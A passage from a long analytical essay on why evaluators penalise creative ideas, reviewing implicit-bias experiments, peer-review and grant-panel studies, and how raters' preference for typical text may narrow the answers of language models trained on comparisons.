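| One-solution essay and feeling uncertain about an idea | positive | 0.20 |
| Feeling uncertain and implicit bias | positive | −0.13 |
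| Implicit bias and creativity rating | negative | −0.33 |

The middle correlation has the wrong sign, although with 140 students it could easily be due to chance. Mueller and colleagues could say that their theory is about wanting to get rid of uncertainty, which is different from feeling uncertain. Someone who badly wants a single right answer may settle on one quickly and feel sure of it. That defence is reasonable, but it means the researchers should have checked whether the essays made students want to get rid of uncertainty. They checked only whether students felt uncertain, so we don't know if the essays had the intended effect.

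### Did creativity fall or did practicality rise?

The IAT score is the attitude to practicality minus the attitude to creativity, so the lottery could have raised it in two ways. The table below illustrates both with invented attitudes. Only the scores in the last column come from the experiment.

| | Attitude to creativity | Attitude to practicality | IAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
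| Lottery, creativity falls | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Lottery, practicality rises | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

In the last row, people like creativity as much as ever and have simply become keener on things that work.

The running shoe ratings are good evidence for the aversion view. Students in the pretest thought the shoe was very practical, so people who had only come to value practicality more would have had no reason to mark it down. Yet the one-solution group rated it as less creative. This evidence isn't decisive, because Mueller and colleagues note that evaluators often treat novelty and practicality as opposites. A student who was thinking about how practical the shoe was might therefore have found it less inventive.

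Researchers could settle this by measuring the two attitudes separately, for example with the affect misattribution procedure that Goncalo later used to study impressions of inventors.

### Does changing an IAT score change anything else?

Even if uncertainty does worsen the implicit attitude, the attitude may not affect ratings. The largest body of evidence on this comes from research on other topics. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures could change implicit measures, but the effects were often weak (*d* below 0.30). Changes in implicit measures did not explain changes in behaviour or in what people said, and the procedures generally had trivial effects on behaviour.

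The creativity experiments look unusual next to these results, with effects on the IAT between about 0.5 and 0.8. Forscher and colleagues also found that procedures meant to induce threat or a specific emotion were among the least effective, yet the horror film shifted scores about as much as the essays did. The essays fit their findings better, because procedures that gave people a goal were among the most effective, and looking for the one right answer is a goal.

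Defenders of the IAT can point to *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), which combined 217 research reports with about 36,000 participants and found that IAT scores were significantly correlated with how people behaved towards members of other groups. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* adds that a test can be too unreliable to diagnose individuals and still help to predict behaviour. But *Understanding Implicit Bias* (Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, 2018) cites a 2013 review as suggesting that the test is a "poor" predictor.

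Both sides could be right, because an attitude can predict behaviour without causing it. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The aversion view requires the attitude to be a cause, and Forscher and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against that than Kurdi and colleagues' results are for it. Still, a creativity rating takes a few seconds and has no consequences for the rater, so an attitude might affect it more easily than it affects most behaviour.

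### How much of the effect passes through the attitude?

Mueller and colleagues estimated that the one-solution essay lowered ratings of the shoe by 0.64 points. When they held implicit bias constant, the estimate fell to 0.56. The difference of 0.08 points, an eighth of the total, is the estimated effect that passes through the implicit attitude. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.24, so the share could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%.

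In the fear study, the effect fell from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.27, so about 40% of it passed through the attitude. Lee and colleagues call this full mediation because the remaining 0.27 was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.066), but that doesn't mean it was zero. The confidence interval for the mediated part runs from 0.07 to 0.37, or about 15% to 82% of the total effect. This overlaps with the range from the essay experiment, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree.

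These shares may be too low, because noise in the IAT weakens the measured link between attitude and rating. The average correlation of 0.50 between two sittings of an IAT suggests that as much as half the variation in scores could be noise. In the essay experiment, the essay, openness and stated attitudes account for about 18% of the variation in IAT scores. If half of all the variation is noise, the remaining 82% would consist of 50 points of noise and 32 points of real differences in attitude. The true link between attitude and rating would then be about 82/32, or 2.6, times as strong as measured. The mediated effect would rise from 0.08 to about 0.21 points, a third of the total. The same correction would raise the share in the fear study to over 90%.

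This is the best defence of the attitude's role, but it probably overstates it. Attitudes can change between two sittings, and the correction treats all such changes as noise. It also assumes the link between IAT scores and ratings is causal, and would magnify a misleading correlation as much as a real effect.

The correlations in the 2012 paper imply that IAT scores and ratings still have a correlation of about −0.20 after adjusting for the essay, openness and stated attitudes. To produce all of this, a single hidden influence would need a correlation of about 0.45 in size with each, and one personality trait is unlikely to be that strongly related to both. But the IAT and the rating scale used the same six words for creativity, which could also contribute to the link. A student who thinks "novel" is a word for gimmicks might be slow to pair it with "sunshine" and also reluctant to apply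 it to a useful shoe.

The order of the tasks slightly supports the aversion view. Students took the IAT before they saw the shoe, so their opinion of the shoe can't have affected their score.

Ratings can also fall without any sign that uncertainty is responsible. In the 2014 experiment with a nearby or faraway inventor, Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan estimated that the indirect effect of distance on ratings through uncertainty was close to zero (95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.052).

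### Nobody rejected an idea

The 2012 paper's subtitle is "Why People Desire But Reject Creative Ideas", but no participant had the chance to reject one. Even the one-solution group rated the shoe, on average, well above the middle of the scale.

Mueller and colleagues could argue that recognising an idea as creative is a first step towards supporting it. That is plausible when a firm or a prize committee asks for the most creative proposal, but less clear when a manager wants the most profitable one. In discussing their own experiments, Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan say they don't know whether changes in creativity ratings affect support for carrying out an idea.

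### The replication record

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either 2012 experiment, meaning a repeat of the same procedure with new people. This includes preregistered replications, where researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The closest is the fear study, in which a different team in another country got similar results with a similar IAT, but with a different source of uncertainty and different ideas. If the team hadn't found similar results, supporters of the aversion view could have blamed the film clips.

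Other researchers nevertheless treat the mechanism as established. Reis and colleagues, for example, cite the 2012 paper for the claim that perceived uncertainty drives biases against creativity, although their own experiments did not test this.

Researchers have tested construal level theory, the basis for the 2014 experiments, much more thoroughly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. In one part, 2,973 people imagined moving to a flat either just outside their own city or far away. They then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door.

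The prediction was that people who imagined the distant flat would choose more abstract descriptions. The original experiment, with 68 people, found a *d* of 0.55, but the new one found 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Distance in time had a very small effect (0.08, compared with 0.92 originally), and making an event less likely had no clear effect. Distance between people seemed to make thinking more concrete, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive.

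A critical commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the poor results to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. It also reports that a reanalysis and a new study both found an effect of distance in time. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result for distance in space, because leaving out people who failed a comprehension check hardly changed it. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation on a separate project, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate, even though the new samples were 2.5 times as large.

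These failures make abstract thinking a doubtful explanation for the results of the 2014 experiment that compared a nearby inventor with a faraway one. The inventor's location may still affect ratings, since Calderon and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate ideas. The experiments with "why" and "how" writing tasks are less affected because they don't rely on distance. In earlier tests of the questionnaire, asking people directly to think in abstract or concrete terms had a very large effect on their choices (*d* = 1.42).

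### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. An exact calculation gives 64 people per group to detect a *d* of 0.5 and 394, about six times as many, to detect a *d* of 0.2.

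The next table shows the approximate power of the main uncertainty experiments.

| Experiment | People compared | Power if *d* is 0.5 | Power if *d* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 28 and 45 | 54% | 13% |
| Essays | 70 and 70 | 84% | 22% |
| Fear against anger and happiness | 65 and 127 | 90% | 26% |

Low power also makes significant results likely to exaggerate the true effect. With groups of 28 and 45 people, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.48 to be significant. If the lottery's true effect were 0.2, any significant result in the predicted direction would be at least 2.4 times too large.

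All three experiments found a significant effect on the IAT. If the true effect were 0.2 in each, the chance of all three being significant would be less than 1%, while with a true effect of 0.5 it would be about 40%. So either the effect is larger than 0.2, or there are failed experiments that nobody published, or the researchers had some freedom in how they analysed the data. A preregistered replication would help rule out the last two.

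Experiments need fewer participants when they compare each person's responses across conditions. Reis and colleagues calculated that 51 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.40 in their hand-tracking experiments, because everyone made both kinds of choice. This design would work for comparing novel ideas with familiar ones. It would be harder to use for uncertainty, since people may still be thinking about the lottery when the next part begins.

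### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would randomly assign the attitude as well as the uncertainty:

1. Half the participants get $5 for certain. The other half have a 50% chance of $10 and learn the result only at the end.
2. Within each half, some people first do a task that repeatedly pairs creativity with pleasant words, while the others do a similar task with unrelated words. Forscher and colleagues found that procedures linking concepts in this way were among the most effective at changing implicit measures.
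3. Everyone reports how uncertain they feel. A random half also take separate implicit tests for creativity and practicality, so that the researchers can see whether taking the tests affects the ratings.
4. Everyone rates a mixture of good and poor ideas, some novel and some familiar, and then divides real money among them. The researchers have already established how good each idea is by testing it with customers.

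The important question is whether the lottery lowers ratings of novel ideas less among people who did the pleasant pairing task. Researchers would need about 785 people in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two drops in ratings. That is far more people than any of the uncertainty experiments had, but only about a quarter as many as Calderon and colleagues tested.

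If the aversion view is right, the lottery should lower the ratings and funding of novel ideas, including poor ones, and the pleasant pairing task should reduce the drop. If the task improves people's implicit attitudes but their ratings fall just as far, the attitude is probably a side effect of uncertainty and not the cause of the low ratings. If the lottery has no effect once both groups can expect the same amount of money, the 2012 result probably came from the prospect of a gain, or from chance.

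## Is the penalty a mistake, and does it appear outside the laboratory?

A low rating for a novel idea is a problem only if the idea deserved a higher one. A bicycle company that rejects a hinged saddle may miss a bestseller, or it may avoid making saddles whose hinges break.

### What makes a low rating a mistake

To call a rating a mistake, researchers need a measure of the idea's quality that doesn't come from the judges, such as sales or an audience's reaction. They also need to count both the good novel ideas that judges reject and the poor ones they accept.

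Suppose a firm receives 100 novel ideas, of which 20 would succeed, and two panels judge them.

| Panel | Good ideas accepted | Good ideas rejected | Poor ideas accepted | Poor ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 |
| Lenient | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The lenient panel funds 6 more good ideas than the strict panel, but also 12 more poor ones. It does better only if a success earns the firm more than twice what a failure costs. Otherwise, the strict panel does at least as well, even though it rejects half of the good ideas, which looks like a bias against novelty.

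Researchers can test whether judges are unfair to novel ideas in particular by comparing novel and familiar ideas that received the same rating. If novel ideas rated 5 out of 7 later do better than familiar ones rated 5, the judges marked the novel ones down too far. A novelty penalty is not always a mistake, because a judge who makes the best possible cautious estimates will pass this test and still rate good novel ideas below equally good familiar ones.

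Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, similarly argue that even if reviewers' ratings predict citations well, we can't tell how useful a journal's reviews are without knowing what share of submissions was suitable and what share the journal accepted. They estimate that 78% of the papers a leading chemistry journal accepted were suitable. That would be unimpressive if 75% of all submissions were suitable, and excellent if only 20% were.

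Researchers can sometimes follow rejected work too. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, tracked 331 papers that one journal had rejected and found that 243 later appeared elsewhere. Those 243 had a relative citation rate of 1.1, compared with 1.6 for the papers the journal had published. The editors seem to have chosen fairly well, although appearing in the journal may itself have attracted citations. Neither of these studies was about novelty.

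Most laboratory experiments on creative ideas have neither the independent measure nor the two counts. The circus study, which measured the public's reaction to every act, is an exception.

### Medical researchers judging new proposals

In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues reported a novelty penalty in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They published a revised analysis as *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016).

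The school asked for new approaches to an endocrine disease. It offered 12 prizes of $2,500, with $1 million in research grants to follow, and received 150 short proposals. The 142 reviewers were researchers at the school with an average of 101 publications. About a third had published on the disease, another third had a co-author who had, and the rest had no connection with it.

The researchers divided the proposals at random into ten blocks of 15 and assigned each reviewer to a random block, so each proposal had about 14 reviewers. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reading them. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact.

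A librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers then measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 22 million articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 10 of those pairs are new, its novelty is about 15%.

In the 2012 analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty (11 percentage points) lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, enough to move it down about seven places out of 150. In the 2016 analysis, the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty was associated with higher scores. The penalty appeared even though the organisers had encouraged unconventional proposals.

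However, the researchers could randomly assign reviewers but not the novelty of the proposals, and the size of the penalty depends heavily on how they adjusted for other differences. The simple correlation between a proposal's novelty and its score was only −0.03 in the 2016 paper. After adjustments for the topic, the author's record and other features, the penalty was about 0.8 points per standard deviation, three times the 2012 estimate. The full adjustments were possible for only 689 of the 2,130 ratings, which must come from about 50 proposals, a small number for separating the effect of novelty from that of other differences.

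Boudreau and colleagues had no direct measure of the proposals' quality, so they used the author's record as a rough guide. Adding more details of that record to the analysis hardly changed the penalty, which is some reassurance that it doesn't just reflect weaker proposals. But a scientist's past papers may be a poor guide to the quality of one new idea. Authors with more publications received lower scores when citations and other features were held constant. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals might be worse on average, in which case the low scores would not be a mistake.

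Reviewers also rated each proposal's feasibility. When Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for these ratings, the penalty shrank by 23%, so doubts about feasibility seem to explain some of the penalty but not most of it.

### Reviewers are harsher on their own subject

Separately, reviewers closest to a proposal's topic gave scores about one point lower than the most distant reviewers, probably because experts notice more faults. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing a proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications. Because they assigned reviewers at random, we can be more confident that closeness caused the lower scores.

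This is easy to confuse with a novelty penalty, but a proposal can be close to a reviewer's subject and still combine ideas in a new way. If reviewers were protecting their own work from new rivals, those whose work was closest to a novel proposal should have marked it down most. The researchers found no sign of this, but their estimate (−0.38 points, standard error 1.06) was too imprecise to rule it out.

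### Journals accept more of the novel papers

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found an advantage for novel papers rather than a penalty among 27,323 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences.

The researchers counted a paper as novel if it cited pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together, such as one on immunology and one on fluid mechanics. They ranked each paper's pairs from most to least unusual and measured novelty by the pair a tenth of the way down. They used the middle pair to measure how conventional the paper was overall, so a paper could be both novel and conventional.

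The journals accepted 32% of the papers. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional fifth. Papers tended to do best if they were mostly conventional but included some unusual combinations.

The preference for novelty came more from editors than from reviewers. Reviewers' recommendations were barely related to novelty overall, although reviewers at the physical science journals slightly favoured it. Among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell* the difference was 18 points.

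Missing papers may have exaggerated this preference. The researchers needed the published version of each paper to measure its novelty, and they couldn't find one for 46% of the papers that *Cell* had rejected. Suppose a journal accepts 20 of 100 novel papers and 20 of 100 ordinary ones, and that 50% of the rejected novel papers are never published, compared with 40% of the rejected ordinary ones. Among the papers that can be found, the acceptance rate would be 33% for novel papers (20 of 60) and 29% for ordinary ones (20 of 68), a gap of four points even though the journal treated both groups equally. An imbalance of this size could account for much of the overall gap of 5.9 points, but the gap at *Cell* would require a far bigger one.

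The study also doesn't establish that the journals were right to prefer novel papers. Those papers received slightly more citations in their first year. In the smaller group with five years of data, they received fewer, though that result depended on the adjustments.

### Why proposals and papers may fare differently

The two studies measured different kinds of novelty. A scientist who applies a standard method to a new disease may create a pair of keywords that nobody has used before while citing the usual journals, so the work would look novel by its keywords but not by its citations. The choice of measure can even reverse the result. Breadth of citation could also be used as a measure of novelty, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that papers citing a wider range of journals were less likely to be successful. The most novel papers may also have been less extreme than the most novel proposals,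 and the medical reviewers mainly penalised extreme proposals.

Scientists also choose what to submit. The medical school had asked for unconventional ideas, and a wild hypothesis takes little work to describe in a few pages. By the time scientists write a paper, they have probably dropped many of the novel projects that failed, and they may send *Cell* only the best of what remains. Deichmann, Cattani and Ferriani (2024), in *Recognizing, evaluating, and selecting new ideas*, warn that this kind of survivor bias begins before anyone evaluates an idea. Editors may therefore see better novel work than proposal reviewers do, and treat it more favorably for that reason.

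Papers also contain results, which can persuade reviewers of an idea they doubted. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers who value surprising findings still reject surprising proposals. A finding can surprise reviewers only if they thought it unlikely, and a proposal has no results to change their minds.

Reviewers can apply the same standard to proposals and finished papers and still rank the same two hypotheses differently. Suppose they think a surprising hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and would be worth 5 points if it were, while an ordinary one has an 80% chance and would be worth 1 point. As proposals, they are worth 0.5 and 0.8 points on average, so the reviewers prefer the ordinary one. If both turn out to be true and the scientists have convincing data, the papers are worth 5 points and 1 point, so the reviewers prefer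 the surprising one.

Evidence from other funders is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues that found a penalty for high-risk research at the European Research Council. It also cites a 2018 study from Japan that found competitive grants produced more novel work on average than internal block funding, but only among high-status scientists. Funders may have treated status as evidence that an unusual project would work, or may simply have favoured well-known people.

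*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) measures how far American education projects differ from proposals that the National Science Foundation had funded earlier. This measure doesn't need reference lists, which proposals often lack. But the projects all received funding, so the comparison can't show whether reviewers rejected novel proposals more often.

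### Researchers choosing projects that divide reviewers

If doubt puts people off novel ideas, we might expect them to avoid projects that reviewers disagree about. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (*Choose Your Moments*, 2023) tested this with 313 biomedical researchers who had held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers played the official who decides which projects to fund, and ranked four real, anonymised projects in each of four rounds. Each project came with 30 reviewers' scores, which the experimenters had invented and assigned at random.

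Participants cared most about the average score, but they also preferred projects with more varied scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in variance raised the chance of choosing a project by 1.8 percentage points, about a tenth of the effect of a similar increase in the average score. Their preferences imply that they would favor a project averaging 6.3 out of 9 with widely spread scores (a variance of 9.5) over one averaging 6.5 with similar scores (a variance of 2.3). The NIH ranks projects mainly by their average score and would normally prefer the second.

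The preference for varied scores was stronger for projects close to the participant's own research and almost disappeared for distant ones. In a second experiment, 250 other researchers chose four of ten projects and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop a project with more varied scores. When the budget grew instead, they showed no clear preference for adding such projects.

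These choices had no consequences, and only about 9% of the researchers contacted completed the experiments. A bigger limitation is that Carson and colleagues varied how disputed the projects were, not how novel they were. Johnson and Proudfoot found that judges disagree more about novel products and films, but neither the medical reviewers nor the journal reviewers disagreed more about novel work. If that is typical of science, a preference for disputed projects would do little to help novel ones.

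### Company research panels

In *Evaluating novelty*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017) studied 556 research proposals that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Panels of senior colleagues could fund all, some or none of the amount requested. The researchers measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs in a proposal that did not appear in the firm's database of staff expertise. A proposal could therefore count as novel even if its ideas were familiar outside the firm.

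Panels granted the largest share of the money requested when proposals were of middling novelty. The share peaked when about 26% of the pairs were new, and 39% of proposals were more novel than that. The peak moved towards less novel proposals when panels had more to read, and towards more novel ones when their members had more varied expertise. The researchers found no evidence that panels tolerated more novelty in proposals from a member's own office, although they had expected this.

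A very novel project may be a bad investment for one firm even if it would suit another. "Why research something that we'll never actually be able to implement?" asked someone involved in allocating the money. Criscuolo and colleagues did not know how the funded projects turned out or what the rejected ones would have achieved, so they could not tell whether the panels were too cautious. They also did not assign workloads or panel members at random, so busy panels may have differed from others in unmeasured ways.

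### Which explanation fits the field results?

The study of medical proposals provides modest evidence that the penalty reflects ordinary judgement. Reviewers gave higher scores to slightly novel proposals than to the least novel ones, which is hard to explain if they disliked novelty itself. But caution about uncertain impressions wouldn't by itself lower the average score of very novel proposals, so reviewers must also have expected them to be worse, misunderstood them or disliked them. Boudreau and colleagues favour misunderstanding, arguing that experts judge unfamiliar work by what they already know. All the reviewers had the same role, so we can learn little from the study about the effect of responsibility.

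The journal results count against a general aversion to novelty and against the claim that responsibility makes people value novelty less. Editors make the final decision, yet they liked novel papers more than reviewers did. The results still fit a broader version of the second view, in which a role's effect depends on what the job rewards. An editor at *Cell* needs striking papers, while a manager may mostly need to avoid expensive failures. The contrast between papers and proposals favours the explanation that reviewers are using ordinary judgement, since a paper's results give them a good reason to trust a surprising idea.

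The experiment with divided scores also fits the third view best. Participants who knew a subject well could judge a project for themselves and had less need for other reviewers to agree. Their preference for some disagreement is hard to explain under the aversion view, which assumes that people try to get rid of uncertainty. The budget cut gives the second view some support because it changed the decision participants faced and made them less willing to keep disputed projects.

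The findings on company panels support the second and third views about equally. A heavy workload changes the evaluator's situation, but it also leaves less time to understand an unfamiliar proposal. Varied expertise makes it more likely that someone on the panel will understand the proposal.

None of these researchers measured implicit attitudes, so a hidden aversion to creative ideas could still contribute to the penalty. Novel papers do better than novel proposals, which could be because a paper's results remove the doubt that triggers the aversion. But ordinary judgement would produce the same difference, so researchers can't distinguish the two explanations by comparing acceptance rates for papers and proposals.

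## What the three views predict for people who compare model answers

Companies that build AI language models pay raters to compare the models' answers, then train the models on the raters' choices. If raters mark answers down for being novel, a model could learn to avoid unusual answers.

### How comparisons train a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. They usually then have it imitate example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Training on comparisons comes next and has four steps:

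1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, such as "How can I keep my bicycle saddle dry?"
2. A rater chooses the better answer.
3. Developers fit a *reward model* to many such choices. This second model gives every answer a score, or reward, which should be higher for the kinds of answers that raters choose.
4. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

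In step 3, developers usually assume that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer whose reward is 1 point higher has a 73% chance. So if 73% of raters choose the waterproof cover over the hinged saddle, the cover's reward should be 1 point higher.

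The penalty in step 4 stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the choices.

When raters compare two answers, only the gap between the ratings matters, so uncertainty won't change their choice if it lowers both ratings equally. The 2012 essay experiment and the later one on fear can't rule out an equal drop, because participants rated only creative ideas. The experiment with four ideas for student life is more useful, since thinking about "how" clearly lowered ratings for only the two creative ones.

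Which answer people choose also depends on what they are asked. Developers often ask which answer is more helpful rather than more creative. The students Rietzschel studied chose much less original ideas when looking for the "best" ones, so some unusual answers will lose because nobody asked for originality.

### Three sets of predictions

The experiments behind the three views used shoes, circus acts and business pitches, not answers from language models, so the predictions below are inferences.

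The aversion view predicts that unusual answers will lose more often when raters feel unsure, even about something unrelated to the answers. A company could test this by telling half its raters that a lottery will decide their bonus. Telling raters that every question has one right answer should have a similar effect, because that was also the point of the one-solution essay in the 2012 experiment. The view also predicts that raters will penalise unusual answers, good or poor, while still saying that they value creativity.

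On the second view, the penalty should depend on the rater's task and role. Checking an answer step by step makes people think about how to carry it out, which should count against the hinged saddle. Raters who have the final say should also choose unusual answers less often than raters who know the company will combine their choice with others'. A sign that others liked the answer should reduce this effect, as it did for the password pill. The prediction about responsibility is the less certain of the two, because Dennis found no penalty from an economic mindset and NIM found that responsibility sometimes increased the weight managers gave to novelty.

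If raters are simply using ordinary judgement, they should assume that unfamiliar answers are closer to average than they look. They will then underrate good unfamiliar answers and overrate poor ones.

| View | Two equally good answers | Two equally poor answers | What should strengthen the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | the unusual one loses | the unusual one loses | feeling unsure, or being told that one answer is right |
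| Mindset and role | the unusual one loses | no clear prediction | step-by-step checking, or having the final say |
| Ordinary judgement | the unusual one loses | the unusual one wins | knowing little about the subject |

The third view also predicts that raters will disagree more about unusual answers. Developers who discard comparisons on which raters disagree, hoping to remove careless choices, would then discard more of the comparisons that include unusual answers. Suppose the average rater thinks one answer in a pair is better by 1 point, and raters' opinions of the gap follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point if both answers are familiar and 3 points if the better one is unusual. About 84% of raters will choose the better answer in the first case and 63% in the second.

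If five raters judge each pair and the developers keep only the pairs on which at least four agree, they will keep about 82% of the familiar pairs but only 46% of the pairs with an unusual answer. The unusual answers still win about 86% of the comparisons that remain, but the filter leaves the reward model with less evidence about unusual answers, including good ones.

### Raters favour typical text

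The most direct evidence about raters concerns typicality, or how probable and familiar a text is. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed that raters favour typical text even when it is no better. They called this typicality bias and based it on research showing that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and that text that is easy to process seems truer and better.

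They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token that a base model gave each answer, then estimated how strongly typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

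The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated higher. That chance was 17 to 19 percentage points higher than for an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival. The weight was slightly smaller, at 0.46 to 0.49, when Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

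This bias is moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance. But equally correct answers can differ in quality. Familiar phrasing may make an answer easier to follow, in which case raters were right to call it more helpful. The estimate also comes from ratings of individual answers that the researchers later paired, and people may choose differently when they compare two answers directly.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability. The rate ranged from about 52% to 62%, where 50% would mean no relationship. It was lowest, at 52% to 56%, for summaries that people had judged, and was 57% to 60% for a dataset that GPT-4 had judged. The researchers could not control for correctness in this test, so the more probable answers may often have been the better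 ones.

### How a small bias can narrow a model's answers

Training can turn a modest preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model. Let *p* be the probability that the starting model gives a particular answer, and *π* the probability after training. In step 4, developers try to maximise the average, over the trained model's answers, of

$$r - b \log\frac{\pi}{p}$$

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *b* is the weight on staying close to the starting model. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the average. This is true only if the expression has the same value for every answer, which means that

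$$\pi \propto p \, e^{r/b}$$

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the answer's true quality, *q*, and a bonus for typicality, *a* log *p*. Substituting *r* = *q* + *a* log *p* gives

$$\pi \propto p \, e^{q/b} \, e^{(a/b)\log p} = p^{\,1 + a/b} \, e^{q/b}$$

If the answers are equally good, the factor containing *q* is the same for all of them and cancels. The trained model then gives each answer with probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 + *a*/*b*. Any typicality bias makes this power greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

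For example, suppose a starting model produces one of two equally funny jokes, the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. If *a* equals *b*, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68, so the trained model produces the first joke about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68) and the second about 6%.

| *a*/*b* | Power | First joke | Second joke | Chance of hearing the same joke twice |
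|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 89% | 11% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 6% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 97% |

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help, because a perfect reward model would reproduce their bias perfectly.

The result depends on *b* as much as on the raters. Suppose raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers 59% of the time, or odds of about 1.42 to 1. If *b* is 1, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the typical answer by 1.42. If *b* is 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.42 to the power of 10, or about 33.

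The estimated weight of 0.57 has to be divided by the number of tokens in an answer before it goes into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while *p* is the probability of a whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, *a* is 0.57/100, or 0.0057. If *b* is 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, not 6.7, and a split of 80% to 20% becomes only 81% to 19%. In answers this long, a split of 80% to 20% reflects a tiny difference in typicality per token, which raters would hardly notice. The factor of 33 applies to answers whose typicality differs by a full standard deviation.

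The formula also describes the ideal end point of training, which developers may stop well short of.

### Typicality bias doesn't by itself show aversion

A rater who likes familiar text and a rater who dislikes creative ideas could make the same choices in HelpSteer. The aversion view differs in claiming that the penalty on creative ideas grows when people feel uncertain. Zhang and colleagues analysed existing ratings and did not vary how uncertain anyone felt, so their results can't show whether this is true. The explanations they suggest, such as people liking what they have seen before, are closer to a plain preference for the familiar.

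A text's probability is also a poor measure of how creative it is. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read fiction passages by people and by language models. The writers made 8,618 judgements of short expressions, and the researchers counted an expression as creative if it was novel, made sense by itself and suited its context. They measured how unusual the wording was by comparing it with the trillions of tokens used to train two open models.

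Writers were more likely to find an expression creative if its wording was more unusual. Yet they judged about 91% of the most unusual quarter of expressions not to be creative, including GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the expressions they found creative had less unusual wording than average. One writer admired the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" despite its common wording.

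Raters who favour probable text may therefore mostly be avoiding text that doesn't work. They will still reject some creative answers, because unusual wording is more likely than ordinary wording to be creative.

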